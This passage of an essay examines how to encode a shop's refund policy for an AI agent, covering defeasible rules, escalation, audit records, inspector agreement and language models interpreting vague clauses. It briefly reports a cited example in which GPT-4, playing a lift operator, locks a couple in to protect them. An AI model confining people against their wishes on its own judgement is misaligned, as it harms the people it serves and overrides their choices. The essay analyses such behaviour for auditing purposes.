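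COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, describes the method as bracketing, in which the user confirms the vague concept so the encoded law never has to represent it. The statute also suited the experiment because it was relatively self-contained and no court had interpreted it when the work began.

A qualified answer would serve the shop's auditor well. "Deny the refund on order 70, if the scratch is a sign of misuse" shows exactly where judgement enters. But an agent can't pay a refund conditionally, so somebody has to answer before the engine can return a verdict. Once they do, the derivation may contain only this:

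```
Misused(70).   Therefore Deny(r9).
```

### Ranking rules and exceptions

Clause (d) is an exception to clause (a), and the policy doesn't state whether it is also an exception to clause (c). Defeasible logic, which the philosopher Donald Nute developed in the 1980s, represents such relations directly. A defeasible rule supports its conclusion unless a competing rule defeats it, and a ranking records which rules prevail over which:

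```
r1: requested within 30 days   =>  refund
r2: signs of misuse            =>  no refund
r3: requested after 30 days    =>  no refund
r4: reasonable hardship case   =>  refund

r2 > r1        r4 > r3
```

In a standard version of the logic, a conclusion follows if at least one applicable rule supports it and every applicable rule against it ranks below an applicable rule for it. When the hospital patient asks for a refund on day 34, rules r3 and r4 both apply, and r4 ranks higher, so the shop should pay.

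If her headphones are also cracked and an inspector has marked them as misused, the policy supports neither "refund" nor "no refund". Concluding "refund" would require r4 to prevail over r2 as well, but the policy doesn't rank them. "No refund" doesn't follow either, because no rule prevails over r4. The auditor can see that the managers never decided whether hardship excuses misuse.

In FORGE and Cedar, a prohibition overrides any permission, so the engine would deny the refund. It would even deny a refund to the patient with undamaged headphones, unless the coder wrote the hardship exception into the prohibition on late requests. The log would contain an ordinary denial, with no sign that two clauses had conflicted.

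Exceptions also depend on how the program treats missing information. Sergot and colleagues ran into this with a section of the Act on newborn babies found abandoned in the United Kingdom. The law presumes that such a baby was born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Suppose that a program treats anything it can't prove as false, and that nobody knows who the parents are:

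1. The program can't prove that the baby has a qualifying parent.
2. It therefore concludes that the baby has no qualifying parent.
3. It takes this as showing the contrary, so the presumption fails.
4. The baby isn't a citizen under this section.

This is the opposite of the Act's intended effect. Sergot and colleagues solved the problem by requiring positive evidence that both parents were known and that neither qualified. The shop could make the same mistake if it wrote `not Undamaged(order)` as the test for misuse, because it would then deny a refund for every item nobody had inspected.

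They also point out that a conclusion reached by default may have to be withdrawn when new facts emerge. If someone later identifies the baby's parents and neither qualifies, the program no longer concludes that the baby is a citizen. An auditor who replays an old refund decision must therefore use the facts the engine had at the time, because today's facts might produce a different verdict even if nobody made a mistake.

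Ranking settles which rule prevails once both apply. Somebody still has to decide whether a month in hospital makes an exception "reasonable".

### Passing the case to a person

The engine can also return no verdict and escalate the case. The shop might have it treat scratches of up to 2 millimetres as wear, treat those above 20 millimetres as misuse, and send the rest to Weber. This closely follows Hart's picture, with the engine handling the core cases and a person deciding those in the penumbra. For order 70, the auditor would see that the engine escalated the case, who decided it, and whatever reason that person recorded.

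Escalation works better for vagueness than for open texture. The coder can foresee that some scratches will be borderline and write a rule that escalates them, but she can't write one for headphones with home-made software if nobody has thought of that possibility. If the headphones have no scratches, the engine allows the refund and nobody reviews the case. Fuller's truck raises the same problem, because nothing triggers escalation when the engine has the fact `Vehicle(truck)`.

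The shop also has to decide what happens while a case waits. If the agent can't pay until Weber replies, and she has no deadline, an escalation can amount to an unrecorded denial. An auditor should therefore count unanswered escalations along with the verdicts.

### Duties that arise from a breach

Some rules, which philosophers call contrary-to-duty rules, apply only after another rule has been broken. For example, the shop might add a rule that if the agent has paid a refund without the required approval, it must report the payment to a manager the same day. Such rules matter more for audits, which often begin with a breach, than for policy engines, which are meant to prevent breaches.

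Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that they are surprisingly hard to formalise. In his example, a man ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. He doesn't go. These four statements are consistent, and none follows from the others. Standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation, writes "it ought to be that" as O. With g for going and t for telling, a natural translation is:

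```
1. O(g)
2. O(if g then t)
3. if not g then O(not t)
4. not g
```

Lines 1 and 2 imply that he ought to tell them, O(t), but lines 3 and 4 imply that he ought not to, O(not t). The logic doesn't allow both, so a sensible set of rules becomes contradictory.

Rewriting line 2 or line 3 doesn't help, because the rewritten rule follows from another line and so adds nothing. If line 2 becomes "if g then O(t)", it follows from line 4, because the logic counts an "if" statement with a false condition as true. If line 3 becomes "O(if not g then not t)", it follows from line 1.

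The shop's rules can have the same structure. The agent ought not to make unapproved payments; it ought to be that if the agent makes no unapproved payment, it files no incident report; and if the agent does make one, it ought to file a report. After an unapproved payment, the standard logic would yield both a duty to report and a duty not to. A Datalog policy avoids this contradiction because it has no general operator for "ought" and treats the unapproved payment as an ordinary fact that triggers a duty to report. In *Logic of Violations* (2006), Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo instead write such duties as a chain, in which each duty takes effect when the previous one is violated.

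The chain lets an auditor see that an agent broke one rule by making an unapproved payment but obeyed another by reporting it the same day. A log that records only "comply" or "violate" for the whole case would not show this distinction.

### Judgement moves into the facts

None of the four treatments removes judgement from clause (c), and this is the main objection to premise 5. Someone still has to choose the number for a threshold, fill in an open predicate, supply the ranking and the facts for ranked rules, or decide an escalated case. Encoding moves the judgement out of the rule, where people can argue about it, and often into the labelling of facts, where they may not notice it.

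Suppose two warehouse workers, Kaya and Lindner, inspect returned goods. Kaya counts a deep scratch as misuse and Lindner doesn't. A customer who returns headphones with such a scratch will get 90 euros if Lindner opens the parcel and nothing if Kaya does. Both derivations are valid, and both logs are complete by the engine's standards. Nian and colleagues' analysis of audit records offers no remedy because it covers only rules that a program can check.

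Defenders of encoding can reply that this is an improvement. An ordinary email refusing a refund mixes the date, the price and the scratch in one paragraph, while an encoded policy separates them. The auditor can then recompute the date and the price and concentrate on the scratch, the one fact that needed judgement. She can also list every order marked as misused, compare Kaya's rate with Lindner's, and have someone else inspect a sample.

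The reply is right, but only if the shop keeps a record of the judgement itself. For order 70 it might look like this:

```
Misused(70) = true
judged by:   Kaya, 14 August
question:    "Does the item show signs of misuse?"
guidance:    version 4
evidence:    photographs 1-3
reason:      "Deep, straight scratch, unlikely from normal wear"
```

The photographs matter most, because without them nobody can judge the scratch again after the shop has resold or scrapped the headphones. The auditor also has to sample items marked as not misused, because customers will rarely report a label that is wrong in their favour. For a review to have any effect, somebody must have the authority to overturn a label and to revise the guidance.

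Suppose the auditor draws 50 inspections and asks a second inspector to judge the photographs without seeing the original labels. They agree on 41 items, or 82%. If each inspector marks a fifth of the items as misused, they would agree on 68% by chance (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for full agreement:

(0.82 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.44

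That is only moderate agreement. It shows that "signs of misuse" leaves a good deal to the judgment of the person applying it, though it doesn't show which inspector is right.

If yes-or-no labels prove too unstable, the shop could ask inspectors for comparisons instead. *Comparative judgement for experimental philosophy* reports an experiment on the park rule in which participants saw pairs of possible vehicles and chose, for instance, which was the better example of a vehicle. Combining many such choices gives each object a score. Inspectors could choose which of two photographs shows clearer misuse, and the managers could then decide where on the resulting scale refunds should stop.

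Isolating the judgement helps much less with clause (d). If the coder writes `Allow(a) :- ReasonableException(order)`, the predicate contains nearly the whole decision and the derivation merely repeats it. The auditor still has to review the reasons for the exception, as she would without an engine.

### Asking about facts and asking about rules

Another way to treat clause (c) is to break misuse into plainer features. An inspector might record whether the headphones have a deep scratch, a torn cushion or a missing part, and the engine would infer misuse from any one of them. An experiment suggests that this gives different answers from asking about misuse directly, although it looks more objective.

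In *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in flats and a code for online comments. Each prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, they collected judgements of 2,000 images or texts from 20 online workers per item in each of two groups. One group reported which features were present without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted an item as a violation if it had any of the three. The other group read the rule and judged whether the item broke it.

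People found fewer violations when they judged whether the rule was broken. On average, the share of workers whose answers implied a violation was 15 to 20 percentage points lower for meals and dogs, and up to 8 points lower for clothing and comments. The two groups differed significantly on 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments.

Some of the gap might come from counting any one of three features as a violation, since each feature adds another chance of a mistaken "yes". But workers who judged the rule were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 individual features. Context doesn't explain the gap either. The researchers told another group what the features were for, such as deciding whether clothes suited an office, and that group's answers still differed significantly from those of people who judged the rule.

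The workers applied invented rules with nothing at stake, and the experiment can't show which group was right. It does suggest that the shop would refuse more refunds if it derived misuse from a checklist than if it asked Kaya whether the customer had misused the headphones. A log with only `Misused(70)` doesn't show which method the shop used, so the auditor needs the wording of the question. She should also make sure that a second inspector answers the same question as the first, because otherwise any disagreement between them may come from the form.

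The same problem affects software that does the labelling. Balagopalan and colleagues trained models on both sets of answers, and those trained on the feature reports found more violations than human judges did under all four codes. A shop that trains a model to recognise scratches and then uses it to detect misuse should expect it to be too strict.

### When language models apply the rule

A language model can judge the photographs instead of Kaya. It works faster, but different models, or the same model at different times, can interpret the same rule differently.

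*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4, an older model, plays a lift operator bound by Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to let a human being come to harm. A couple want to go to the lobby, unaware of a deadly epidemic and a curfew, and the model locks them in the lift to protect them. Later in the story, it lets them out because further confinement might do more harm than good. The first law can support either decision, so an auditor who has only the law can't tell which decision broke it.

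He and colleagues argue that legal systems limit disagreement about what a rule means through institutions that AI developers mostly lack. Legislatures leave records of what they meant, agencies issue detailed regulations, courts follow earlier rulings, and judges share conventions for reading a text. He and colleagues tested computational versions of two of these practices. One rewrites a rule until a panel of models gives more consistent interpretations of it, and the other adds instructions on how to interpret the rule.

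They measured disagreement as entropy. For a yes-or-no question, where p is the share of judges who answer "yes", the formula is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

If ten judges split five to five over whether a scratch is misuse, the entropy is 1, the maximum. If they split nine to one, it is about 0.47, and if they all agree, it is 0. On 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, both methods made the panel's judgements significantly more consistent.

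The shop could use either method, by replacing "signs of misuse" with "damage that normal use at home would not cause" or by instructing the model to resolve doubts in the customer's favour. But low entropy only shows that the models agree. It would be 0 even if ten models all mistook a manufacturing fault for misuse.

Conflicts between principles produce disagreement too. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Jifan Zhang and colleagues gave twelve models scenarios that forced a choice between the kinds of principles developers set for their models. The models' responses diverged significantly in more than 70,000 scenarios. The researchers designed the scenarios to be difficult, so this figure doesn't show how often models would disagree in everyday work. They found that strong divergence often pointed to a contradiction or an ambiguity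 in the developer's written principles. An auditor could likewise use divergence between models to find the clauses of a policy that need a ruling.

Some systems instead settle disagreement between models by a vote. *AudAgent* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) presents a tool that checks whether an agent follows its privacy policy when handling personal data. Several language models independently turn the policy into a formal list of data types, with the conditions for collecting, processing, disclosing and keeping each one. The tool then checks which lists are equivalent in meaning and adopts the version that the majority of models produced.

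A majority vote helps when there is a right answer and the models make independent mistakes. If each of three models is right 80% of the time, the majority is right in 89.6% of cases (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). The gain shrinks or disappears if the models misread the policy in the same way. If a policy allows disclosure to "trusted partners" without defining them, there may be no right answer, and a two-to-one vote hides that from the auditor, who would learn more from the individual votes than from the winning version.

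Zheng and colleagues also found that many of the privacy policies they examined contained no explicit safeguards for highly sensitive data such as social security numbers. Their tool blocks operations on such data anyway, overriding the policy. This protects users, but the rule comes from the tool's designers, so an auditor who traced a blocked call back to the written policy would not find the rule there.

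### The case for leaving the policy in plain language

If someone has to judge the hard cases anyway, the shop could give the whole written policy to a capable language model and have it apply the clauses in light of their purpose. The model might take into account that a courier made the scratch, consider what clause (c) should mean for home-made software, and flag the split refund on order 52 as an evasion of clause (b). The refund engine would do these things only if a coder had anticipated them.

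Legislators often choose broad standards for similar reasons. He and colleagues point out that open wording leaves room for circumstances nobody can predict, and can help people with different views agree on a text. They add that its value depends on institutions that guard against misinterpretation. Balagopalan and colleagues conclude that judging a violation is a holistic process that doesn't divide neatly into finding facts and applying a rule. They warn that automation built on this division may create "a false promise of objectivity". `Misused(70)` looks as objective as a delivery date, but it depends on this kind of judgment.

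But this makes review harder, even for the simple clauses. When the model refuses a refund, the auditor can't be sure, even from its written reason, whether it misjudged the scratch, miscounted the days or was influenced by the customer's rude tone. She also loses the replays and solver proofs that an encoded policy allows. She can still have people judge a sample of the cases again, but she would have to reopen the whole case for every disagreement.

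The shop can use different methods for different clauses. It can encode clauses (a) and (b), which depend on dates, amounts and approvals, and have a person or a model judge misuse and hardship under the written text, with a recorded reason for each judgement. Managers can resolve recurring disputes in dated rulings that bind later cases. If they decide in September that home-made software counts as misuse, the auditor can check later refunds against that ruling, but she has no grounds to fault Kaya for allowing one in August.
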